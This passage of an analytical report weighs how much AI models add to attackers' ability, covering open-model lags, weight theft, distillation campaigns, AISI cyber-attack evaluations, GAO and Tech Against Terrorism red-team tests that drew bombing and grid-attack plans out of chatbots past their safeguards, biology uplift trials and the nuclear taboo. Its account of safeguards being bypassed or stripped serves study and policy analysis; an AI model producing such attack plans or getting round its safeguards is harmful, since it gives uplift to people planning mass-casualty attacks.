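| Soviet Union behind the United States, atomic bomb | 4 years 1 month | A successful test explosion |
| Open behind closed models, general ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months | A score not significantly lower |
| Open behind closed models, general ability, stricter rule (Epoch AI) | 6 months | A higher central score |
| Open behind closed models, short cyber tasks (AISI) | 4 to 5 months | A similar success rate |
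| Open behind closed models, simulated network attack (AISI) | Just under 7 months | A similar number of steps completed |

The Soviet lag ended with an explosion about as powerful as the American one, but the AI lags are measured by benchmark scores, which don't directly show what a model could do in a real attack. AISI's simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that gets halfway through it might make no progress against a well-run bank. A score can also understate what an attacker could do. Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security company Semgrep, told SC Media that in his tests the software built around a model made more difference than the choice of model.

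The lags are also measured from different starting points. The Soviet lag starts with the first American test, when the United States had only just acquired the bomb. The AI figures start with the public release of a closed model, which its developer may already have been using for months, so the lag would be longer if measured from the developer's first use. Epoch's index also omits models without enough published results.

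Public benchmarks may also make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half. But it warns that some private testers ran open models through outside companies that may have run them poorly, which would exaggerate the gap.

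It is unclear whether open models are catching up. Epoch's earlier estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so open models have fallen slightly further behind in general ability. On cyber tasks, AISI found that the lag had shrunk; it had been six to ten months through most of 2025. But the models GLM-5.2 had caught up with came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen.

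The July test of Kimi K3 shows how large those advances were. The researchers asked it to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 gained full control of the target with none of the flaws, while the best American models did so with 20 on average. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten tries. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have obtained those results from them.

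By November the gap between open and closed models looked smaller, at least on some tasks. The testing company Vals ran models through two simulated attacks on company networks. An open DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the tasks on average, and OpenAI's restricted cyber model completed 81 per cent, according to the Russian site The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. The Vals tests and the Chrome test measure different skills, so they do not show that open models closed the whole gap in four months. Still, Anthropic's forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months now seems reasonable.

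### The price of a fixed capability

Economists and AI researchers measure the fall in AI prices by tracking the lowest price of any model that reaches a given level of performance. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that this price was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the level. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the fall at a factor of five to ten a year. Both estimates show the price falling fast, but the range is too wide to be of much use for forecasting.

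The disagreement has several causes. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Newer models often write many more tokens before they answer, so the price per token can fall faster than the price of a finished task. Companies may also sell below cost to win customers. Finally, a cheap model may reach the chosen score because its developer trained it for that test, in which case the price of the underlying ability has fallen less than it seems.

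In AISI's tests, the savings from using a cheaper model varied widely. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well on the short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, and cost $0.28 per task compared with $12.50, a factor of 45. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17, a factor of two and a half. AISI based each comparison on tasks that both models solved every time, so the results exclude harder tasks that a cheaper model might fail.

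A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model and $1.19 with V4-Pro. But V4-Pro did not get as far, so the lower cost is not a price drop for the same capability.

None of these prices is an obstacle to a single attack. The difference between $85 and $1.19 would have been negligible to Aum Shinrikyo, as it would be to a government. The fall in price matters more to small criminal groups and to attackers who want to try thousands of targets.

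### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies the weights of a closed model gets all its abilities, including those the developer has withheld from the public, without the developer's monitoring, but needs hardware to run it. Getting into the developer's systems could take months or years of preparation, though copying the weights may then take little time. A 1.4-terabyte file, the size of Kimi K3's weights at half a byte per parameter, would take about three hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

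The standard framework for judging a developer's defences comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It lists 38 ways to attack a developer and proposes five security levels, each meant to stop stronger attackers than the last. A company at the first level can probably stop an amateur, and one at the second can probably stop a professional who takes easy opportunities. A company at the third level can withstand criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and one at the fourth can withstand the routine operations of the most capable states. The fifth level is for those states' top-priority operations, which might employ a thousand people for years and cost up to a billion dollars. Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could reach the fifth level at the time, and that doing so would probably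 require help from national-security agencies.

AI developers have tightened their security, but have not claimed to be safe from a state-sponsored operation to steal their models' weights. In May 2025 Anthropic announced new protections for its weights, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Such limits can make a theft take weeks instead of hours, giving the company time to notice. Under Anthropic's policy, the protections were not meant to stop state-sponsored programmes that specifically targeted the company.

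Few thefts of AI technology are publicly documented. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on an internet forum. LLaMA was well below the frontier and Meta had already shared it widely, so the case shows how fast copies spread more than how well a company can guard a secret. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The files concerned chips and datacentres.

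Neither case involved the weights of a closed frontier model. That is only mildly reassuring, because a state that had stolen such weights would have strong reason to keep quiet, and nothing would be missing from the developer's systems. The Soviet theft of bomb secrets also stayed hidden for years. In written testimony to the House committee on China in 2026, Yusuf Mahmood argued that efforts to take American AI would escalate and might eventually rely heavily on the Chinese security services. His forecast fits RAND's view of what a determined state can do.

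Armed groups are much less likely than states to steal model weights. RAND's third level already covers attackers with about ten skilled people and a million dollars, and few terrorist organisations have hackers that good. An employee who sympathised with a group would be a greater danger; the FBI blamed an insider for the 2001 anthrax letters.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them, without having to break into the owner's systems. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The developer needs a reasonably good model to start from, the hardware to train it and, if the stronger model's owner objects, a way to get the answers without permission.

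In 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed to be connected with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek and others were trying to "free-ride" on its investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). On 23 February Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through the fraudulent accounts it had found. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

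Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the campaigns lasted from weeks to months, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The practice continued after the accounts were closed. In June, Anthropic told the US Senate that Alibaba had held another 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 false accounts since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*.

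On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory naming six Chinese companies. The agencies said distillation was the core of the companies' strategy and that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations* reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington denied similar accusations from the US government earlier in the year.

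Large-scale copying very probably took place, since several companies and three agencies describe it in similar terms. Its contribution to the Chinese models is much less certain. Klein called the gains "substantial" but said Anthropic could not measure them precisely. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. A company that sells access to a frontier model also has an obvious interest in crediting its rivals' progress to copying. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, if that is all there were, look too few to explain a model near the frontier.

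Distillation may also miss the most dangerous abilities. Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but poorly at writing exploits, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters may be the reason. The filters block requests about advanced hacking, so if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's answers, as the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleges, those answers would have included little on the subject. A developer's safeguards would then limit what a rival can copy as well as what a customer can do. This is plausible, but Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking skills. Axios reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced only a month later, was nearly as good at hacking as the American models.

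The company hosting the stronger model can make distillation slower and more expensive by checking users' identities and watching for unusual patterns of questions, but Klein said there was no quick way to stop it altogether. Governments have few legal tools because current American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*).

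Few armed groups could carry out such a campaign, because they would have to train a model on the answers. But they may not need to, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of many of their models. Whatever these companies learn from a closed American model can therefore reach anyone with suitable hardware a few months later. By contrast, the Soviet Union never published the bomb designs its spies stole, and a group that found them would still have had no plutonium.

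## What AI adds to an attacker's ability, and what it does not

Access to a model helps an attacker only if it gives him some uplift over other means, such as web search. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with similar people who have a search engine and every other resource except the model, because the model's answers alone are not enough to measure it.

### Why uplift needs a comparison

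RAND's *Red-Teaming the Risks of Using AI in Biological Attacks* (2024) describes an early test of whether chatbots help people plan such attacks. Several dozen researchers worked in small teams for seven weeks to plan a hypothetical biological attack, some teams with a chatbot and the others with only the internet. Expert judges found major flaws in most of the plans and no significant difference between the two groups. The team with the best score had a chatbot, but according to its logs, the team had taken its plan from published research.

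The experiment would have looked much more alarming without the teams that had only the internet. One chatbot discussed how to cause the most casualties, but the organisers found nothing useful in any of the answers that those teams could not find online.

Some specialists think this is the wrong standard. Jasper Götting of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that getting all the information put together in one answer is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. Information can indeed be public and still hard to find, which is a reason to run the comparison, since people who fail to find the pieces will do worse in the group without AI.

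The result also depends on what the comparison group can use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the AI developer's new model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did. This is a sensible way to decide whether releasing one more model adds to the risk. But if every developer compares its model only with the last one released, each increase can look small while the total uplift over web search becomes large.

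### Cyberattacks

All of the work in a cyberattack is digital, so a model can carry out the attack as well as advise on it. AISI tested this ability when it compared open and closed models on a simulated company network. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps to control all of it.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack by any model. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

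| Model | Results published | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None in 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 in 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 in 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 in 10 |

With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six successes could be luck. But the newer version also succeeded in three of ten attempts on a second simulated network that no model had completed before, built around the computers that control industrial machinery. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and the models were still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

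AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that a model can complete four times out of five, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than expected from that trend. Both succeeded on nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, which take an expert up to twelve hours, so these tests can no longer measure such models properly.

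These results do not directly measure uplift, because AISI did not compare people attacking the network with a model to people attacking it without one. It has only an estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Still, the uplift must differ greatly between attackers. A novice with a foothold in a weak network could hardly have finished the attack alone, so nearly all of his ability to do so would come from the model. A state's hackers could have finished it without the model, so using one would only save them time.

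The simulated network had no defenders, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected one. As for real systems, an unnamed US official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computers during a joint test with intelligence agencies, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Nobody has published the details, and finding a flaw with the owner's cooperation is easier than using it while the owner tries to stop you.

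Sceptics who accuse Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities argue, among other things, that GPT-5.5 does about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) discusses this argument. It is a good reason to doubt that Mythos is unique, but not that it is capable, since GPT-5.5 also completed AISI's simulated attack.

Large developers decide in advance which levels of capability call for stricter safeguards. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, this level includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. If Astra fits that description, its abilities go well beyond what tests on an undefended network can measure.

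This is OpenAI's judgement of its own model, and outsiders can only partly check it. A "Critical" rating may be good advertising, but it also requires OpenAI to withhold capabilities from most customers, so advertising is unlikely to be the only reason for the rating.

### Bombings and attacks on the power grid

Someone planning a bombing needs materials and has to go to the target, so advice is a smaller part of the work. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, tested how much attack advice popular chatbots would give. Its investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They asked two of the chatbots, chosen at random, about a bombing meant to kill many people, and the other two about an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm.

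GAO published the results on 18 November. The safeguards on all four chatbots stopped some requests, but the investigators still got usable information from each one in under 12 hours. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, all four suggested targets in major American cities. GAO called the plans "largely viable", and experts told it that the bombs would explode and the attacks on the grid would have an effect.

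One company pointed out to GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third received harmless answers, a third were refused, and a third received safer answers than the investigators had asked for. This offers limited reassurance, because an attacker can keep asking and needs only a few useful answers.

The plans also contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* mentions inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a date when the intended event was not taking place. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that Kevin Walsh, who directed the work, said the mistakes were in the plans to attack the grid and the bomb plans had none.

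GAO acknowledged that four tests are too few for any statistical conclusion. The tests also do not show which chatbot is safest, because the scenarios differed between chatbots. MeriTalk reports that the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience to write the plans, and OpenAI complained that readers could not always tell which details came from ChatGPT.

Anthropic made the more important objection, that GAO had no comparison without AI and so had not measured uplift. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its task. Cybernews nevertheless writes that the chatbots did in hours what would normally take weeks or months, a claim nobody tested. GAO could have tested it fairly easily by giving other investigators the same scenarios, a search engine and 12 hours.

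All four companies said they had improved their products since the spring. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 of the responses and reported that the model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, but nobody outside the company has verified this.

GAO showed that these chatbots would give an attacker plausible plans, but not that he needed them. The People's Will made its own bombs in 1881 without such help. Chatbots would probably be most useful to someone with no accomplices and no technical background, who would otherwise have given up or made an obvious mistake.

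For *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses to 27 models. It judged that about a third of the responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what is easy to find with a web search. The models refused completely in 57 per cent of cases. Two open-weight models with their safeguards removed complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

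Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 came out safest, and Tech Against Terrorism concluded that whether a model was open or closed was not what mattered most. That may be true of models as their developers release them, but the two altered models show that we can infer little from it about an open-weight model after someone has changed it. A less capable model can also look safe in such a test because it can give less help.

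Tech Against Terrorism calls the help "uplift", but a grader judged this from the text of the answers, and nobody tested what people could do with or without them. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about safeguards than about attackers' ability. The same is true of a test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate. ASIS International reports that eight of ten chatbots in that test helped simulated attackers in more than half of their responses.

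An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reviews terrorists' possible uses of generative AI, from propaganda to planning attacks. It finds that AI can make some of this work more efficient and accessible, but that evidence of a fundamental change in terrorism is limited. The later tests by GAO and Tech Against Terrorism do not contradict this, because both are about the answers chatbots give.

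### Biology and chemistry

The best studies of how much AI adds to an attacker's ability are in biology, where the amount depends greatly on whether the work is done at a desk or in a laboratory.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps novices with desk work in biology. The study gave 57 novices difficult questions and computer exercises from eight sets, some of which took up to 13 hours. Participants with access to several mid-2025 models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores.

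Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On a test of problems in virology experiments, experts averaged 22 per cent and novices with AI 28 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent. Some of that difference is because those models were newer, but Zhang and colleagues also found that participants did not use the models they had as effectively as they could have.

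In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Such high scores worried people, but nobody knew whether a novice could use the answers to do successful laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. Half of the participants could use only the internet. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Everyone had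 safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but nobody taught them any biology. They had to work out the procedures themselves and choose the right materials from a list.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

AI may have made a difference despite this null result. So few people succeeded that the confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means AI could have cut the chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. With the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

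The rest of the data show signs of a modest benefit. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In growing human cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

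Models that beat virologists on tests gave novices little help in the trial. Part of the reason must be that lab work takes skills that are hard to put into words, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. But the models also often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended unsuitable materials, and novices couldn't tell. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio and RAND later studied the participants' conversations and found frequent errors, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This makes the trial less reassuring about later models, since developers can reduce errors in advice even if novices' practical skills don't improve.

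The trial was easier than a real attempt because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to buy anything or hide, and did the tasks separately instead of as one project. It was harder because they could not study at home or ask a person for help, and they had only eight weeks, while Aum Shinrikyo's biologists had years.

Even a small uplift could matter if it applied to every stage of a project. Like Mueller on nuclear plots, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a plan with many steps will probably fail even with AI, which helps substantially with only the earliest steps. But suppose a plan has seven steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success. If AI multiplied the chance at every step by 1.4, to 70 per cent, the plan would succeed about 8 per cent of the time instead of less than 1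 per cent. The trial gives no good reason to expect that uplift at every step, because it covered only some of the steps and its range for a typical task includes no benefit. But the calculation shows why it is worth running a larger trial to distinguish an uplift of 1.4 from none.

By October 2026 nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relies on the trial of mid-2025 models for its evidence on novices in the laboratory. In November, Reflection said its own laboratory trials were at an early stage. Its finished comparison with Kimi K3 was small, was done only on paper and produced no statistically significant result.

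The public evidence on 2026 models comes mostly from written plans and developers' own judgements. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's safety tests, covers a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans. Plans written with the model scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those written with only the internet, but none was fully workable.

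In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5, a more capable model, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it has no safeguards. It also judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, because a model can save a capable team a lot of work on known weapons without helping it invent a new one. But Anthropic both set the threshold and judged whether the model had crossed it, and an outsider cannot easily tell how close the model came.

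People with some training can ask better questions and notice wrong answers, so they may gain more from AI than novices do, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests. If so, the first large uplift in biology would go to states and to the rare terrorist group with real scientists, though public discussion is mostly about novices. No public trial has yet measured how much AI helps trained biologists at the laboratory bench.

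Researchers have studied chemical weapons much less. Danzig's contrast between growing bacteria and following a chemical recipe suggests that written advice may help more in chemistry, at least for someone already trained. But Aum's chemists already knew how to make sarin, and their worst problems were with their factory and the police.

A laboratory result also does not directly measure the risk of an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. The forecasters associated this result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only a survey of opinion, but it makes sense that risk would rise less than novices' success, since many possible causes of an outbreak do not involve novices with chatbots.

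### Nuclear weapons

No one has run a trial to measure how much AI would help a nuclear weapons programme, and such a trial would need far more than a laboratory and eight weeks. Allison and Herzog instead reason from what the technology can do. They expect AI to help both governments that hide such a programme and the inspectors and intelligence agencies that look for it.

A government could use AI in place of some of the experienced engineers it lacks, both to design a weapon and to produce fissile material. With computer-controlled manufacturing, it might also make parts at home that it would otherwise have to buy abroad, where export officials could notice the purchase. Analysts can also use AI to search satellite images, find suspicious patterns in trade and shipping records, and tell earthquakes from nuclear tests.

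Allison and Herzog put this into a simple model. The balance in year *t* is RAI(*t*) = P(*t*) − D(*t*), where P is a government's ability to avoid detection and D is the rest of the world's ability to detect. A secret programme has the advantage when RAI is above zero. They start P at 20 and D at 50, which gives an RAI of −30, because they think detection is clearly ahead today.

In the model, P grows along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and then more slowly, because commercial demand drives AI progress regardless of its effect on nuclear weapons. D rises in occasional jumps, because governments have usually improved detection only after a shock. For example, inspectors got wider powers after Iraq's programme was discovered in 1991, and analysts began to combine trade and shipping data after Khan's network was exposed.

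The distinction between steady growth and occasional jumps is the most useful part of the model. The numbers are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog present the index as a way to organise the argument, not as a forecast. If detection stayed at 50, P would have to grow by a factor of 2.5 to match it, which could take three years or thirty depending on the growth rate chosen.

Allison and Herzog also discuss another scholar, Montgomery, who doubts that governments will find it easy to build new technologies into their nuclear programmes. Complexity, weak institutions and a lack of tacit knowledge slowed such programmes in the past. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is different because people in most countries already use it. They compare it to drones in Ukraine, where hobbyists who had raced them became the core of the military effort.

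The comparison with drones is weak for nuclear weapons. A skilled hobbyist can learn to fly a military drone with some practice, but someone who uses a chatbot well is still far from able to run an enrichment plant. AI is likely to help most with design, and the Nth Country Experiment suggests that three young physicists could already manage that in the 1960s. Help with operating the plants would be more useful. Libya bought enrichment equipment but had few people who could run it, and a government in that position might get further with a good model to consult. It would still need the plant, the uranium and several years without being discovered or attacked.

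The change is even smaller for a terrorist group. A model may improve the group's design for a nuclear bomb, but the group would still have to steal or buy the fissile material.

### Materials, skill, organisation and secrecy

AI has helped attackers least with obtaining materials. A chatbot "can't go down to the store for you", in Cybernews' paraphrase of Walsh, and the biology trial did not cover acquiring materials. How much protection this gives depends on the weapon. A cyberattack needs no physical materials beyond computers, and small drones are sold to the public, but fissile material is as scarce as it was before chatbots. Walsh expects that AI agents may one day carry out parts of a plan as well as write it. An agent could then order materials, but a supplier or the police could still notice the purchases.

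Tacit knowledge is a harder case, because some of it turned out to be easier to learn than specialists had thought. In the trial, more than half of the internet group grew human cells successfully without a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Online videos had already made the skill easier to learn, and AI may have made it slightly easier still. Automation could help an attacker more. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, AI agents have done better than the median expert at tasks in laboratory automation. If machines do the handling, an attacker needs less manual skill, just as a machine for copying DNA replaced the gifted technician, but he would then need the machines or access to someone else's.

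There is strong evidence that AI adds to an attacker's ability in cyberattacks, where the skilled work is itself digital. A model that can take over a weakly defended network can replace a specialist, and perhaps a small team, for that part of the operation.

The same substitution could make an attacker's organisation smaller. A group that can consult a model needs to recruit fewer experts, which leaves fewer people who could inform on it. This is plausible, but none of the studies tested it. They measured individuals or small teams of cooperative researchers, not groups under police pressure or groups with a leader like Asahara. Few people dared report a failure to him, and better scientific advice would not have solved that problem.

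AI can both help and hurt an attacker's secrecy. A member of a hidden group can ask a model why an experiment failed without revealing himself to an outside scientist, but if the model is hosted, the company behind it can read the question. In GAO's test, the companies' access was not much of a deterrent, because only one company suspended an investigator's account, and it did so after the testing was over. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, though GAO could not tell whether this was deliberate.

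An attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own machine avoids even that risk. But his purchases and workshop remain as visible as they would be without AI.

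## When states use a weapon they hold

States use some weapons far more readily than others. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, but states have used poison gas several times since then and now use hacking tools constantly.

### Why no state has used the bomb again

According to *How Strong Is the Nuclear Taboo Today?* (2018), the Watson Institute's introduction to an article by the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, many people after 1945 expected governments to use nuclear weapons again. The simplest explanation for why they haven't is fear of retaliation. Once the Soviet Union could reach American cities, each side had to expect a nuclear attack in return if it launched one against the other. The United States and the Soviet Union backed away from war over Cuba in 1962, and India and Pakistan fought a war in 1999 without using nuclear weapons, though both had tested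 them the year before.

Fear of retaliation explains much less about why nuclear states held back the bomb in wars against countries without it. The United States lost 58,000 troops in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost about 15,000 in Afghanistan, but neither used nuclear weapons. Britain did not use them either when Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982. A nuclear-armed ally might have retaliated on North Vietnam's behalf, but Argentina had no such ally. Even a formal promise of protection may not be reliable. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the United States might not retaliate with nuclear weapons for a nuclear attack on an ally, because doing so would risk its own survival.

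Tannenwald attributes the non-use of nuclear weapons to a taboo. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* quotes her definition of a taboo as "a particularly forceful kind of normative prohibition" that protects people from behaviour they consider dangerous. Her *Stigmatizing the Bomb* argues that this taboo has made nuclear use "practically unthinkable". She credits its rise to popular movements against nuclear weapons, states without the bomb, the United Nations and the eventual stalemate between the United States and the Soviet Union.

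The best evidence for the taboo comes from leaders who disliked it. At an American National Security Council meeting in March 1953, according to the minutes, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would have to destroy the taboo on atomic weapons. They evidently felt constrained, though perhaps more by other people's revulsion than by their own. Tannenwald's explanation also overlaps with fear of retaliation, because she counts the nuclear stalemate among the causes of the taboo.

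A third explanation is that nuclear weapons are rarely much use in the wars nuclear states fight. In 1967 four scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that tactical nuclear weapons would give the United States no decisive advantage in Vietnam, where the enemy offered few large targets, and that American bases would be very vulnerable if the other side got them too. Before the 1991 Gulf War, General Colin Powell had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops, and he later wrote that seriously damaging one armoured division spread out in the desert would have taken a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. The argument is weaker for the Korean War, where Chinese troops sometimes attacked in large masses.

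Fear of retaliation is probably enough to explain restraint between nuclear states. In other wars, it is hard to tell how much restraint comes from the taboo and how much from the weapons' limited usefulness, because a general who advises that the bomb would do more harm than good is usually counting the political damage as well as the military effect. The war in Ukraine has not settled the question. Russia has threatened to use nuclear weapons against a country that has none, and has not done so. But it also had reason to fear a Western response, China and India had spoken out against nuclear use, and a few small weapons might not have won the war.

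### The survey experiment on Iran

American support for the 1945 atomic bombings has fallen. In November 1945, about 76 per cent of Americans either supported dropping both bombs or wished Truman had quickly dropped many more, according to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*. By 2015 only about 31 per cent held either view, and another 32 per cent would have preferred a demonstration. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 35 per cent thought the bombings were justified, 31 per cent thought they were unjustified and the rest were unsure.

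Scott Sagan suspected that these figures were a poor guide to what Americans would accept in a new war. In 2015 he and Benjamin Valentino ran a survey experiment, published in 2017, that gave Americans a modern version of Truman's choice. In the scenario, Iran has started a war that has already killed more than 10,000 American troops. The president can invade, which would probably kill 20,000 more Americans, or try to end the war by striking a major Iranian city from the air. Depending on their group, respondents read about a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that would kill two million, or a conventional strike that would kill 100,000.

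Most respondents preferred a strike that killed 100,000 people to the invasion, whether or not the strike was nuclear. When the strike killed two million, almost half still preferred it, and 59 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered it, according to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*. Preference is the better measure of what people wanted, because approving of a president's decision is easier than choosing it oneself. Both figures are very high for a strike that would kill a hundred foreign civilians for each American soldier saved.

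Another version of the survey also offered a peace deal, under which Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would have lost his political power but remained a religious figure and avoided prosecution. The deal was chosen by 41.1 per cent of respondents and the nuclear strike by 40.3 per cent. Many people chose a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians when they could have ended the war without a strike or an invasion. Christopher Preble, who wrote the War on the Rocks article, thinks they wanted vengeance, and some respondents' written comments support him.

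In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino conclude that Americans have not developed moral taboos against using nuclear weapons or killing civilians. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* quotes their view that the public is "unlikely to be a serious constraint on any president" who considers using nuclear weapons in a war.

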